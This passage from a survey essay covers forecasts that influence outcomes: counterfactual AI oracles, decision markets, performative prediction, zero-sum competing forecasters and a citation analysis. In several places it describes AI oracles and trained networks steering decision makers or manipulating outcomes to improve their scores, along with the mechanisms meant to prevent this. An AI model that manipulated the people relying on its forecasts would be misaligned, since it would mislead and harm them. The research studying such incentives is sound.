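where S is a proper scoring rule and I_E is 1 in an erasure event E and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the probability of E multiplied by the expected score given E. When E occurs, nobody has read the answer, so the answer cannot affect F. McCarthy's condition that the forecaster must not influence the event therefore holds in every episode that counts. The oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F given that nobody reads its answer.

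This design needs no weighting because it has only one kind of test, whose probability multiplies the expected reward of every answer equally. Erasing one answer in a hundred, for example, makes all the expected rewards a hundred times smaller but leaves their order unchanged. A decision market has a different test for each action, and the forecasts help determine how likely each test is, so the organiser has to correct for those probabilities.

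Hiding the answer also solves both problems with oracles that Oesterheld and colleagues described. The oracle gains nothing by exaggerating to make events more predictable, and it cannot choose among self-consistent forecasts. If a run on the bank has a 30% probability when the newspaper prints nothing, the oracle answers 30%. The method also doesn't require people to react smoothly, because it doesn't involve finding a fixed point.

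One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's variations asks an oracle which of several outcomes is most likely, and how likely it is. A Brier score would be a bad choice, because the oracle could score almost perfectly by naming an outcome that will almost certainly not happen and giving it a probability near zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead derive the score from a convex curve that rises with the probability, so that the oracle expects the highest score from naming the most likely outcome. With the curve q², an oracle that states a probability o scores 2o − o² if the outcome it named occurs and −o² if not. Othman and Sandholm used the same rule for decision markets in 2010, to give an expert an incentive to get the best action taken.

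### The forecast for a world without readers

To show what a counterfactual oracle predicts, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people do see it, investors and customers react, and a company earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erasure events, in which nobody saw the forecast.

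The network's error fell to zero in the events where nobody read the forecast, but not in those where people did. Suppose a company would have earned 6 if nobody had read the forecast. The trained network forecasts 6, people read the forecast, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only forecast that would still be right after people had read it is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. More training would not close the gap, because the network already predicts perfectly what the company would earn if nobody read the forecast. The experiment illustrates the definition but does not test safety, because such a simple network could not have planned to manipulate anyone.

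Erasure and random decisions differ mainly in the situation they test. When the manager hires developer A because of a random draw, he learns how A performs when hired, which is what he wanted to know, as long as A performs equally well however he came to choose her. The draw therefore tests the forecast in the situation that it describes and that the reader cares about. An erasure event tests it in a situation where the reader never had the forecast. If the newspaper prints the oracle's 30%, the probability of a run becomes about 25%, and depositors who relied on the figure were misinformed.

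How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to do. A health authority may prefer a forecast of how an epidemic would develop without the forecast, since it needs to know whether to step in. It is not a problem if the authority's intervention then makes the forecast wrong. Even so, the forecast reflects whatever the authority would have done without it, which may include some intervention. An investor who wants to know what a company will earn, in a market where everyone has read the same forecast, needs a forecast that accounts for its own effects.

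Erasure has a commitment problem like the manager's. An oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work gives useful information only if, after an erasure, people test the treatment and let the automatic system record the result. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicts that they will, its forecast will be for a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, and the two answers can then affect what each oracle is predicting. People therefore have to go without an answer after every erasure, even when the question is urgent. The automatic scoring system must also be impossible to manipulate.

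Armstrong and O'Rourke come closest to a randomised decision rule when they discuss another design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which may only choose from a short list of answers thought to be safe. Suppose people ask it which research project is most likely to succeed. If they fund only the project it recommends, they have nothing to compare the result with. So they could also fund a project picked at random from the list, and reward the oracle according to how much better its recommendation did. As in a randomised decision market, an unrecommended option may be tried at random. But the oracle makes no forecast about the random project, which is there only for comparison. The reward needs no weighting, because the recommended project always goes ahead. However, the judges know what the oracle recommended, and a project may succeed partly because everyone expects it to. Armstrong and O'Rourke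 warn that this design is worst suited to questions where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

### Trial deployments in machine learning

In machine learning, random trials can teach the operator the distribution map. The method that Miller and colleagues proposed assumes that a model shifts people's data in proportion to its parameters, so that a data point equals z₀ + μθ. Here z₀ is what the data point would have been under a model with all its parameters at zero, and μ is the unknown strength of the reaction. The operator proceeds in two stages:

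1. She deploys a series of randomly chosen models and estimates μ from the data by ordinary regression. She then deploys the zero model repeatedly to collect values of z₀.
2. For any model θ she is considering, she adds her estimate of μθ to each stored value of z₀. This simulates the data that the model would produce, so she can search for the model with the lowest performative risk without deploying anything else.

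In their echo-chamber example, where people respond with z = 0.75θ, retraining leads to the worst available model, 0. Two trials are enough to avoid this. Deploying 0 produces a response of 0, and deploying 0.4 produces a response of 0.3, so the operator can infer the slope of 0.75, calculate that the performative risk is −0.25θ², and choose −1 or 1. The same approach partly answers the old objection that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how the public will react. If the wheat forecaster announces $10 one year and $5 the next, and sees prices of $6 and $9, she can draw a line through these points and find the self-consistent forecast of $7.50. She has to assume that the reaction is linear and stays the same from year to year.

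Miller and colleagues compared this method with a general-purpose search that makes small random changes to the deployed model and moves in whichever direction lowers the loss. To get within Δ of the lowest possible risk with d parameters, the number of samples the search needs grows roughly as d²/Δ². For their method it grows only as d/Δ, if the data have about as many dimensions as the model. In the simulation of loan applicants, their method needed a few thousand samples when reactions were weak, while the search had not fully converged after a million. Their method remained almost as accurate when reactions were far too strong for the theory to apply. But this was a favourable test, because the simulated applicants shift their features linearly, as the method assumes.

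The zero model has much the same role as an erasure event, since both provide data free of the forecast's influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle learns only from such data. Miller and colleagues' operator also tries out models that do influence people, and so learns how to influence them. She wants this knowledge because she is seeking the lowest risk, and steering people may lower it. For someone worried about oracles, the same trials would give the system the knowledge that erasure was meant to make useless. Trial deployments also have a drawback that simulations leave out, since a bank that tried out random models would be granting and refusing real loans at random.

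Random trials can be simpler when the forecast affects the outcome only through a choice between a few actions. In the two-action decision, retraining could get stuck on action 1 because the decision maker never tried action 0. If he gives each action even a small chance every time, he will collect data on both. Boeken and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a single round of fitting then produces the correct pair, 0.5 and 0.25, and that further retraining leaves it unchanged. The decision maker doesn't need to estimate how people respond to every possible model, because he forecasts the outcome of each action separately.

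### When a conditional forecast has one right answer

That result requires forecast-invariance, which means that the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action. Boeken and colleagues show how to check this with a diagram of causes and effects. If every route from the forecast to the outcome runs through the action, and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome, then exactly one conditional forecast is correct. Their example is forecasts of global temperature under different air pollution scenarios. Governments may read these and change their policies, but the temperature that follows from a given level of pollution stays the same.

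They also prove a converse. If some route bypasses the action, the diagram alone cannot guarantee that a correct forecast exists. The proof uses a signal sent along that route to make the outcome contradict any forecast. A correct forecast may still exist in a particular case, as it does for the bank, but the forecaster can't count on it without knowing more about how people react.

Sometimes she can close the open route by adding conditions. If reading the market's forecast might discourage developer A, the market could instead forecast A's chance of finishing given that the manager hires her and that she works a certain number of hours. This works only if nothing else, such as illness, affects both her hours and her success. It also makes the forecast less useful to a manager who can choose whom to hire but not how many hours they work. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance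 may be hard to justify in practice.

### Paying only for accuracy

Even when only one forecast is correct, a forecaster may gain by misreporting it if the person who pays her doesn't know how readers will act. Boeken and colleagues show that random decisions don't remove this problem. In their example, action 0 again has a success rate of 0.5 and action 1 a rate of 0.25. The decision maker tosses a fair coin a third of the time. The rest of the time, he takes action 1 only if its forecast is at least 0.4 and the forecast for action 0 is at most 0.4. An honest expert expects a Brier score of about −0.24, but she expects a better score, about −0.22, if she reports 0.4 for both actions, even though both forecasts are wrong.

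Boeken and colleagues propose two ways to remove the incentive to misreport. One ties the forecaster's payment to how well the decision turns out. The other uses only part of the expected Brier penalty, which is (p − q)² + q(1 − q) for a forecast p and a resulting probability q. The first part, which statisticians call a *divergence*, is the penalty for inaccuracy. Only the second part tempts the forecaster to misreport, so they would penalize her for the divergence alone. A correct forecast would then receive no penalty, however uncertain the event.

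The difficulty is that the payer doesn't know q. If he did, he would not need a forecaster. But he can estimate the divergence from repeated cases. Suppose that he takes an action n times after the same forecast f, and that it succeeds in a fraction r of those cases. The estimated penalty is

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtraction is necessary because r varies by chance, which makes even a perfect forecast look somewhat wrong. On average, the correction removes exactly this excess. Two cases are enough. If the true probability is 0.5 and the forecaster says 0.4, the possible results are:

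| Successes in two cases | Probability | Estimated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.24 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.36 |

The average penalty is 0.01, the square of the difference between 0.5 and 0.4. Any single estimate can be far off, and if it is negative, the forecaster receives money. A risk-neutral forecaster cares only about the average, so the method gives her the right incentive even with very few cases. If there are several actions, the payer averages the penalties, weighting each action by how often he took it, and he needs at least two cases of each.

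This resembles Chan's fixed salary with audits, which also stopped rewarding predictability. Chan's auditor had to know roughly what the right forecast was, but here that information comes from repeated outcomes.

The divergence score has an advantage over weighting when the payer cannot say how likely each action was. Boeken and colleagues point out that weighting requires these probabilities, or an estimate of the weighted score that is right on average, and they don't know whether such an estimate exists. In their simulations with between 2 and 46 cases, simply plugging in the observed frequency of each action gave a biased result, although the bias faded as the number of cases grew. (They describe weighting as a method for probabilities that don't depend on the forecast. In fact Chen and colleagues let the final forecasts determine the probabilities, and require only that the payer knows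 them.)

Weighting gives the expert a much stronger incentive than the divergence score to be honest about rare actions. Suppose she tells the original lie, forecasting 0.2 for action 0 and 0.25 for action 1. If the decision maker always takes the action with the higher forecast, he takes action 1, her forecast for it is correct, and her expected divergence penalty is zero. She no longer gains by lying, but she loses nothing either, and he still takes the worse action. If he takes the less favoured action with probability δ, the lie lowers her expected score by 0.09δ, which is less than a thousandth of a point when δ is 0.01. Under weighting, the lie lowers her expected score by 0.09 for any δ above zero. However, weighting occasionally requires enormous payments, which the divergence score avoids.

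Unlike the weighted score, the divergence score can work without forecast-invariance, as long as some correct forecast exists. It therefore applies to the newspaper example. If the forecaster were charged only for divergence, she would expect to pay nothing for any of the three self-consistent forecasts and about 0.003 for announcing 100%. She would have no reason to exaggerate or to prefer a run to an uncertain outcome. She would also have no reason to choose 10% over 90%, so whether depositors run would depend on something other than her pay. The payer would need to see the same forecast published at least twice under the same conditions, which is feasible for an agency that rates hundreds of similar banks but not for a newspaper writing about one.

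## Paying forecasters by results or against a rival

A decision maker can also let a forecaster keep her influence over him but change her incentives. He can pay her a share of his gains, so that she will steer him toward the outcomes he wants. Or he can pay her only for beating a rival who knows as much as she does, which leaves her no reason to steer him.

### An expert with a stake in the decision

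Most work on decision markets assumes that experts care about the decision only because it affects their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier 2011, formally published in 2012) considers an expert who also has a personal stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster how likely it is to rain at the weekend. The mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the risk is low and rent a banquet hall if it is high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

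Suppose the mayor's threshold is 40%, the forecaster believes the risk is 30%, and the kickback is worth as much to her as 0.05 points of Brier score. Claiming 40% lowers her expected score by 0.01 but gets her the kickback, so she lies.

The mayor can prevent this by deducting the kickback from her pay. Under a *compensation rule*, she receives

S(p, y) − b(d, y),

where S is a proper scoring rule, d is the decision that her report leads to, and b is what that decision is worth to her when the outcome is y. Her total gain, including the kickback, is then just S(p, y), so she does best by being honest. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal for her has this form.

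The forecaster may also refuse to take part. If she says nothing, the mayor might rent the hall anyway, which is worth 0.05 to her. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score can be as low as −0.25, so the mayor has to add 0.30 to guarantee that she never loses by forecasting. He could instead pay her 0.05 whenever he chooses the park and nothing otherwise. That is cheaper and removes her reason to lie, but it gives her no reason to be accurate. Boutilier recommends that the decision maker choose experts whose interests match his own or whose stakes are small compared with his, or employees he can require to give forecasts.

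All this requires the mayor to know the size of the kickback. If he knows only that it is worth between 0.03 and 0.05, he might deduct 0.03. The forecaster could then still gain up to 0.02 by getting the hall rented, which is enough to make her exaggerate by up to 14 percentage points. She would claim 40% if she believed 30%, but not if she believed 25%. Such lies change the decision only when the true risk is near the threshold, where the mayor has little to lose. Boutilier derives a general bound on the mayor's loss, and suggests using scoring rules that penalize errors most heavily near the thresholds where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

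Wherever the mayor holds the ceremony, he will find out whether it rained. In a decision market, however, nobody can check forecasts about the action not taken, and deducting the value of the expert's stake does not solve this.

### Paying a share of the results

The decision maker can solve this problem by giving the expert a share of his gains instead of paying her for accuracy. Boeken and colleagues call this a *utility score*. In the two-action example, the decision maker could pay the expert 1 if the action succeeds and 0 if it fails. She then expects 0.5 if her report leads to action 0 and 0.25 if it leads to action 1, so she wants him to take action 0, and an honest report leads him to do so. Boeken and colleagues credit the proof that honesty is optimal under this payment to a 2020 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer.

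A payment that always leads to the best action has to be a share of this kind. Suppose a company wants the highest expected profit and must choose between a product that will certainly earn $1 million and one that is equally likely to earn $2 million or nothing. The two are equally good for the company. If the expert's pay favoured the predictable product even slightly, she would still steer the company towards it when the other product was slightly better. Her expected pay can therefore depend only on expected profit. For this to hold in every such comparison, her pay after any given report must be a fixed amount plus a share of the actual profit.

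The fixed amount and the share can depend on the expected profit that the expert reports, as in Chen and Kash's payment of 2U × u(o) − U². An expert who reports an expected profit of U in effect buys a share of 2U in the actual profit, u(o), for a price of U². The more she expects the best action to earn, the larger the share she wants to buy, so her choice reveals that expectation.

It reveals nothing else about that action. The expert earns the same in expectation whether she describes the first product correctly or claims it is a gamble with the same average profit. A company that must plan its production and borrowing would want to know which it is.

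A decision maker who only needs to know what to do can ask a single expert to recommend an action, which avoids the random decisions that full forecasts require. Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that for a broad class of preferences, including maximising expected value, he can reward the expert so that she recommends the action he would prefer.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that payment by results requires the decision maker to specify how much he values every outcome. Doing so is easy for a company that cares only about profit, but it is one of the central difficulties in making advanced AI systems safe. The method can also fail if the outcome changes what he values or his ability to report it.

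Shares also work less well with several experts. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, describe how to reward advisers who give conflicting advice as an open question. They propose giving a share to only one adviser, who reports her private evidence, and paying the others to forecast that evidence. Suppose a product has a 50% chance of success and each person has run an independent test that gives the right answer two times out of three. Someone whose own test was positive will forecast a 5/9 chance that the adviser with the share also got a positive result, while someone whose test was negative will forecast 4/9, so their forecasts reveal their own results.

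The decision maker can score these forecasts without waiting to see how the product does, so his choice does not affect the scores and he can always take the action that looks best. In simulations where the decision maker had his own evidence, learning agents did about as well as a calculation that used everyone's evidence. But the scheme needs people with separate evidence of the same kind, and it fails if the adviser colludes with the forecasters.

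### Adding a small reward for accuracy

A forecaster can have an excellent record while her forecasts do harm. Van Amsterdam and co-authors made this point about medical predictions in 2025, and an example from Hudson shows how it can happen. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right, since any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other leaves it at 90%. A forecast of exactly 70% has the best expected score, but it leaves these patients without the extra care.

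Even if the hospital asks for one forecast with extra care and one without, a forecaster scored for accuracy does best by reporting a 90% risk without the care and a higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care, 90% of the patients die, and her forecast for the action taken is perfectly accurate. Under the Brier score, she expects −0.09 for this lie and −0.16 for the truth. If the hospital paid her for each survivor, she would want the patients to get the care but would have no reason to state the risks accurately.

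Boeken and colleagues combine the two kinds of payment. The decision maker pays the forecaster an amount equal to his own utility, U, plus a small weight Δ times a proper score, between 0 and 1, for her forecast about the action taken. He has to know that any two actions differ in expected utility by more than Δ. Steering him to a worse action then lowers the first part of her expected payment by more than Δ, and the score can make up at most Δ of that loss.

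In the two-action example, let U be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The actions differ by 0.25, so Δ can be 0.24. If the accuracy score is 1 − (p − y)², the expected payments are:

| Report for actions 0 and 1 | Action taken | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | 0 | 0.680 |
| 0.6 and 0.25 | 0 | 0.678 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.680 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 (the original lie) | 1 | 0.445 |

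The forecaster now loses money if she steers the decision maker to action 1 or misstates the probability for action 0. She can still report any probability below 0.5 for action 1 without losing money, as she can under every payment rule when the decision maker doesn't choose at random.

The limit on Δ is stricter than it needs to be here. With a weight of 1, the payment is Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule plus a constant, and that rule works however close the actions are. The limit matters when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose the company's risky product has a 51% chance of earning $2 million, which makes it slightly better than the certain $1 million. If $2 million has a utility of 1, the products' expected utilities differ by only 0.01. With a weight of 0.24, the expert would steer the company to the safe product to gain about 0.06 in accuracy.

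A decision maker rarely knows in advance how far apart his options are, so he may set Δ too high for the condition to hold. Even then, the expert will give up at most Δ of his utility to improve her accuracy, so a small weight limits his loss.

### Two forecasters and one prize

In Hudson's own proposal, the decision maker asks two forecasters for conditional forecasts, takes an action, and pays each forecaster her own score minus the other's. The payments are *zero-sum* because one forecaster's gain is always the other's loss. The decision maker does not have to put a value on every outcome.

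Let q be the probability of success under the action taken, and let p₁ and p₂ be the two forecasts for that action. Under Brier scoring, the first forecaster expects

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The term q(1 − q), which rewarded earlier forecasters for making events predictable, appears in both scores and cancels. If the second forecaster is honest, the first forecaster's expected score is −(p₁ − q)². Boeken and colleagues had to estimate this same penalty for inaccuracy from repeated cases, but here the rival's forecast replaces the repetitions.

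In the two-action example, the original lie raised a lone forecaster's expected score by about 0.06. With an honest rival, she would gain nothing even if the lie got the decision maker to take action 1, because both forecasters would score equally well on it. The lie might also fail. In one version of the scheme, the decision maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast he receives for it. If the liar gives action 0 a probability of 0.2 and her rival gives it 0.5, he takes action 0, and she expects to lose 0.09. She could get him to take action 1 by claiming 0.51 for it, but she would then expect to lose about 0.07.

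Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this scheme, the decision maker takes the best action and both forecasters describe it honestly. An equilibrium is a pair of reports such that neither forecaster could earn more by changing hers alone. With two forecasters, the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Each expects exactly zero in equilibrium, since either could guarantee zero by copying the other.
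2. If one has overstated a bad action so much that the decision maker takes it, the other can tell the truth about that action and expect a profit. The reports were therefore not an equilibrium.
3. If one has understated the best action, the other can report it honestly. The decision maker then takes it, and the honest forecaster again expects a profit.

Hudson shows that a decision maker who maximises expected utility can average two forecasts instead of ignoring the less favourable one. With three or more forecasters, averaging can fail because one honest forecaster may not be able to outweigh the others. In an earlier version of the paper, *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) proves that averaging still works in equilibria where no group of forecasters could gain by changing their reports together.

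The forecasters have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions not taken, but a rival can sometimes exploit a drastic lie. Suppose one forecaster gives action 1 a very low probability. The other can claim just over 0.5 for it, so that the decision maker takes it. She profits if her forecast is less inaccurate than the first, which happens under the logarithmic rule if the first forecast is below about 8%, but never under the Brier rule in this example.

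The decision maker could make honesty strictly best for every action by always taking an action on which the forecasters disagree, whenever there is one. But any small error in a forecast would then make him choose an action for reasons unrelated to its merits. Choosing randomly among actions that look acceptable is safer. Chen and colleagues' method must give every action some chance of being chosen, including disastrous ones. Hudson shows that with two forecasters, the decision maker can rule out the disastrous actions and still make honesty strictly best for the remaining ones.

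Forecasts for very broad actions can still influence the outcome in other ways. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast about each restaurant but not about each dish. A forecaster could make him order something cheap by predicting that he won't enjoy his meal. The diner can prevent this by describing the options in more detail. That may produce a very long list, but he can repeatedly split it in half and ask which half would lead to the better result, so a thousand options take only about ten comparisons.

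### Training a model against itself

Hudson tested the scheme on small neural networks in an artificial decision problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. A separate, randomly generated network set the true probability of each outcome, based on the action and eight variables describing the situation. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually chose actions that looked good according to the forecasts. Training rewarded the forecaster for accuracy on the chosen action and accounted for how its forecasts affected the choice. Ordinary training ignores that effect, but including it gave the network a direct incentive to steer the decision.

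The experiment compared three ways of training:

- The network received its own score, with no rival.
- The network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made the same forecasts.
- The network made two slightly different forecasts, because training randomly switched off some of its units each time, and these competed against each other.

Without a rival, the network became the most accurate of the three on the actions the decision maker took. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. With either kind of rival, accuracy improved on both measures and the decision maker's utility kept rising to a higher level.

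In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition against an identical copy had almost the same effect as ordinary training that ignores the forecaster's influence. This is expected, because when two forecasts are identical, changing the action does not change the difference between their scores. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed the steering faster and more completely than ordinary training did. Hudson suggests that the forecaster that is more accurate about a neglected action benefits if the decision maker takes it, which helps the network correct its old errors.

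The results support the theory, but in a favorable setting. Both forecasters were the same network, so they had almost the same information. The simulated decision maker also gave every action some chance of being chosen, whereas the main theorem is about a decision maker who never chooses at random. Hudson reports no major change when the choice was limited to actions of above-median utility, but several actions could still be chosen. The experiment also cannot show how a much more capable system would behave when it reasons about its rival.

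### What rivals might still do

When two forecasters who know the same things are paid by the difference between their scores, neither can gain by making events more or less predictable. Making an outcome harder to predict lowers the rival's score, but it lowers the forecaster's own score by the same amount, so the difference does not change.

The reply fails when one forecaster knows more than the other. Suppose the manager in the hiring example asks two forecasters about developers A and B, whose true chances of finishing on time are 70% and 80%. Both forecasters know B's chance, but only one knows A's, and the other believes it is 40%. If both report what they believe, the manager hires B and neither forecaster earns anything. The better-informed forecaster can do better by steering the manager towards A, the developer her rival misjudges. If she claims that A's chance is 81%, the manager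 hires A and she expects to earn (0.4 − 0.7)² − (0.81 − 0.7)², or about 0.08.

Traders did the same in ordinary decision markets, where the formula for expected profit is identical. Hudson avoids the problem by assuming that both forecasters know the true probabilities, so neither makes an error the other could exploit. In the extreme case, a rival knows nothing and always answers 50%, which gives it a Brier score of −0.25 whatever happens. Subtracting that constant from the informed forecaster's score does not change the forecaster's incentives, so it would again want the most predictable action.

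This limits the scheme's use with human experts, whom people consult partly because they know different things. Hudson points out that it is a smaller problem for two copies of one AI system. The scheme also assumes that forecasters cannot affect the outcome except through their forecasts. A forecaster who could secretly delay developer B's project would profit by predicting the delay when her rival did not expect it.

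The same kind of payment could work for a published forecast. Suppose the newspaper prints one forecaster's probability p of a bank run, and a second forecaster sees it and submits a secret forecast. The second does best by submitting f(p), the probability that results from the publication. The first forecaster's expected payment is then −(p − f(p))². As under the divergence score, she does best with any self-consistent forecast and has no reason to prefer one to another. Unlike the divergence score, this payment would work for a single event, but both forecasters would need to know how readers react.

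### Many small forecasters

A forecaster also has little reason to exaggerate if her report barely affects what people see. In the biased coin example, the self-consistent forecast was 75%, but a single forecaster paid by Brier score did best by announcing 83.3%. Suppose that people see only the average of several forecasts, and that each forecaster receives the Brier score of her own. If all of them know how people react, the equilibrium forecasts are:

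| Number of forecasters | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% |
| 10 | 75.6% |
| 100 | 75.1% |

Each of the hundred forecasters is penalized in full for her own error but moves the average by only a hundredth as much, so she gains almost nothing by exaggerating. The public forecast can still influence the coin as strongly as before. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for a model of a prediction market, in which, if each trader has little weight, the equilibrium price is close to a self-consistent forecast. As with retraining, the market could still settle on a forecast of 90% that helps to ruin the bank, even though no trader gained by pushing it there.

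Machine-learning researchers had reached a related conclusion about firms. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's performative power as its ability to change people's behaviour through its algorithm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a firm can gain at most a constant times this power by steering people. A firm with no performative power can do no better than fit its model to people's current behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues, working later and with a different model, describe their market result as analogous to Hardt and colleagues' limit on how far a market equilibrium can be from performatively stable models.

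Competition between firms works differently from competition between traders. In the model by Hardt and colleagues, a monopoly has the most performative power. A firm has more power if it can personalise its predictions and less if its customers have other options. If two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes, neither has any power, because customers can leave a firm that tries to steer them. Similarly, economists have long known that two sellers of identical goods competing on price are enough to drive profits to zero. Real platforms are rarely perfect substitutes, so their power has to be measured. Hardt and colleagues propose doing this using abrupt differences in how a platform displays content, because the effect of a more prominent position on people's behaviour gives a lower limit on the platform's power.

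## Who cites whom

Oesterheld and colleagues explained how their result about prediction markets related to the work on performative power. Other researchers writing about forecasts that influence events often make no such connection, even where another literature had already proved something similar. Reference lists are a simple way to find out which connections researchers have made, and when.

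### Six reference lists

The table below covers the complete reference lists of six papers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper on counterfactual oracles and the 2020 paper in which Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction each set the direction of a literature. Chan, Hudson, and Oesterheld and colleagues each apply scoring rules to forecasts that influence events, so they had reason to look at more than one literature. The sixth paper is the survey of performative prediction by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who both helped found the field.

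A list counts as citing a literature if it has at least one entry of the following kind:

- *Decision markets*: a paper about choosing an action on the basis of conditional forecasts, such as Othman and Sandholm's from 2010. Papers on scoring rules in general, or on ordinary prediction markets, do not count.
- *Performative prediction*: the 2020 paper or later work that builds on it. Older work on strategic classification does not count.
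- *Oracle work*: research on AI systems that only answer questions. Other research on AI safety does not count.
- *The 1954 economists*: Grunberg and Modigliani's paper or Simon's.

| Paper | Year (version) | Entries | Decision markets | Performative prediction | Oracle work | 1954 economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and O'Rourke | 2017 (June 2018) | 19 | No | Too early | Yes | No |
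| Perdomo and colleagues | 2020 (March 2021) | 42 | No | Founding paper | No | No |
| Chan | 2022 | 20 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | 2023 | 54 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardt and Mendler-Dünner | 2023 (May 2025) | Over 100 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hudson | December 2024 | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Publication dates explain only one of the missing citations. Armstrong and O'Rourke could not have cited a field that began in 2020, but every other "No" in the table concerns work that was already in print. The main papers on decision markets had appeared by 2014, and researchers were writing about oracles by 2012.

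The titles have to be matched by hand. The 2018 version of the oracle paper is called *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, but Chan, Oesterheld and colleagues, and Hudson all list it as *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* and spell the second author's name O'Rorke. An automated search for the exact title would have missed all three citations.

The six papers in the table were chosen for their relevance, not at random, so we can't use them to estimate what proportion of papers cite another literature. The table also includes no paper from the decision-market literature itself. The papers from 2010 to 2014 came too early to cite performative prediction, and the table doesn't show whether more recent ones do. Researchers may also know about work they don't cite. Tuomas Sandholm, for example, has worked on both decision markets and performative prediction.

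### Two starting points with no shared sources

Armstrong and O'Rourke's reference list has no entry in common with that of Perdomo and colleagues. Eighteen of Armstrong and O'Rourke's 19 references are about artificial intelligence, including ways to confine a powerful system, predictions of when one might exist, and methods for learning what people want. The other is Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 article on proper scoring rules, from which they take the definition that their reward depends on. They therefore knew the standard theory of rewarding forecasts, but they cite nothing from its branch on forecasts that people act on.

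Perdomo and colleagues cite no work on scoring rules. They acknowledge that performativity is a broad concept in the social sciences, philosophy and economics, and refer the reader to an article by the sociologist Kieran Healy and a book on whether economists make markets. They group the technical work they consider most relevant under five headings: data that drift over time, strategic classification, causal inference, convex optimization and reinforcement learning. In their abstract, they describe performativity as well studied in policy-making but neglected in supervised learning, which is machine learning from examples with known answers. The existence of decision markets does not contradict this claim, because it covers only one branch of machine learning.

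The list nevertheless includes papers by three researchers who have also worked on decision markets or prediction markets. Yiling Chen, who had shown with other co-authors how random decisions give participants in a decision market an incentive to be honest, appears for a paper with Lily Hu on fairness in the labour market. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Sanmay Das have both published on prediction markets. Vaughan appears for a co-written paper on the unequal effects of strategic manipulation, and Das for one on allocating services to homeless people. Perdomo and colleagues cite Chen and Vaughan for their research on fairness, and they cite Das's paper in an appendix, next to two papers on predictive policing.

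The 1954 economists are also missing. The list includes Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, so it covers the mathematics that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon relied on, but not their application of it to public forecasts. Three years later, Oesterheld and colleagues used Brouwer's theorem to reach the same conclusion as the economists, without citing them. A short proof from a standard theorem doesn't need a source, so the omissions don't affect the mathematics. But readers of either paper would not learn that economists had already debated at length what such a proof establishes about real forecasts.

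### Chan connects oracles to performative prediction

The reference list of Chan's 2022 paper is the earliest of the six to cite two of the three literatures. Chan names Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper as the most closely related work. Chan also briefly cites Perdomo and colleagues, along with work on strategic classification, as machine-learning research on how models change their own data.

Chan claims only to extend the standard model of forecasting a yes-or-no event to include both influence and audits. The paper also brought two fields together, but Chan doesn't claim this.

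Chan also cites three papers on experts who misreport to increase their own reward when an algorithm combines their advice. One is by Vaughan, David Pennock and others, and Pennock had worked with Yiling Chen on the design of prediction markets. Like Perdomo and colleagues, Chan cites people who studied prediction markets but not their work on them. Chan therefore proved that symmetric scoring rules fail when forecasts influence events without mentioning that Othman and Sandholm had proved a failure of symmetric rules in 2010. The theorems cover different situations, so neither makes the other redundant. But a reader who knew both would have wondered whether Othman and Sandholm's solution, an asymmetric rule, could also help in Chan's setting.

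For economics, Chan goes back to Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a model fitted to past data can fail when a government acts on it, because people change their behaviour in response. This is closely related to the 1954 problem, but Lucas was writing about policies, not published forecasts.

### Oesterheld and colleagues cite all three

Oesterheld and colleagues are the first in the table to cite all three literatures, and they explain each one in terms of the reaction function f. In a decision market, they point out, forecasts are performative because the decision maker responds to them, so the decision rule is part of f. Researchers on decision markets therefore usually assume that the person who pays the expert knows something about f, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues assume that she does not. A decision maker who follows Chen and colleagues' advice to sometimes choose at random is changing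 f to improve the expert's incentives.

Oesterheld and colleagues treat performative prediction as the more general framework, with their forecasts as a special case. Researchers in that field usually try to minimize a given loss, while Oesterheld and colleagues ask which score to choose. They also say where their theorems strengthen or resemble earlier ones. They cite five papers on performative prediction and, from the oracle literature, both formal publications and two online forum posts.

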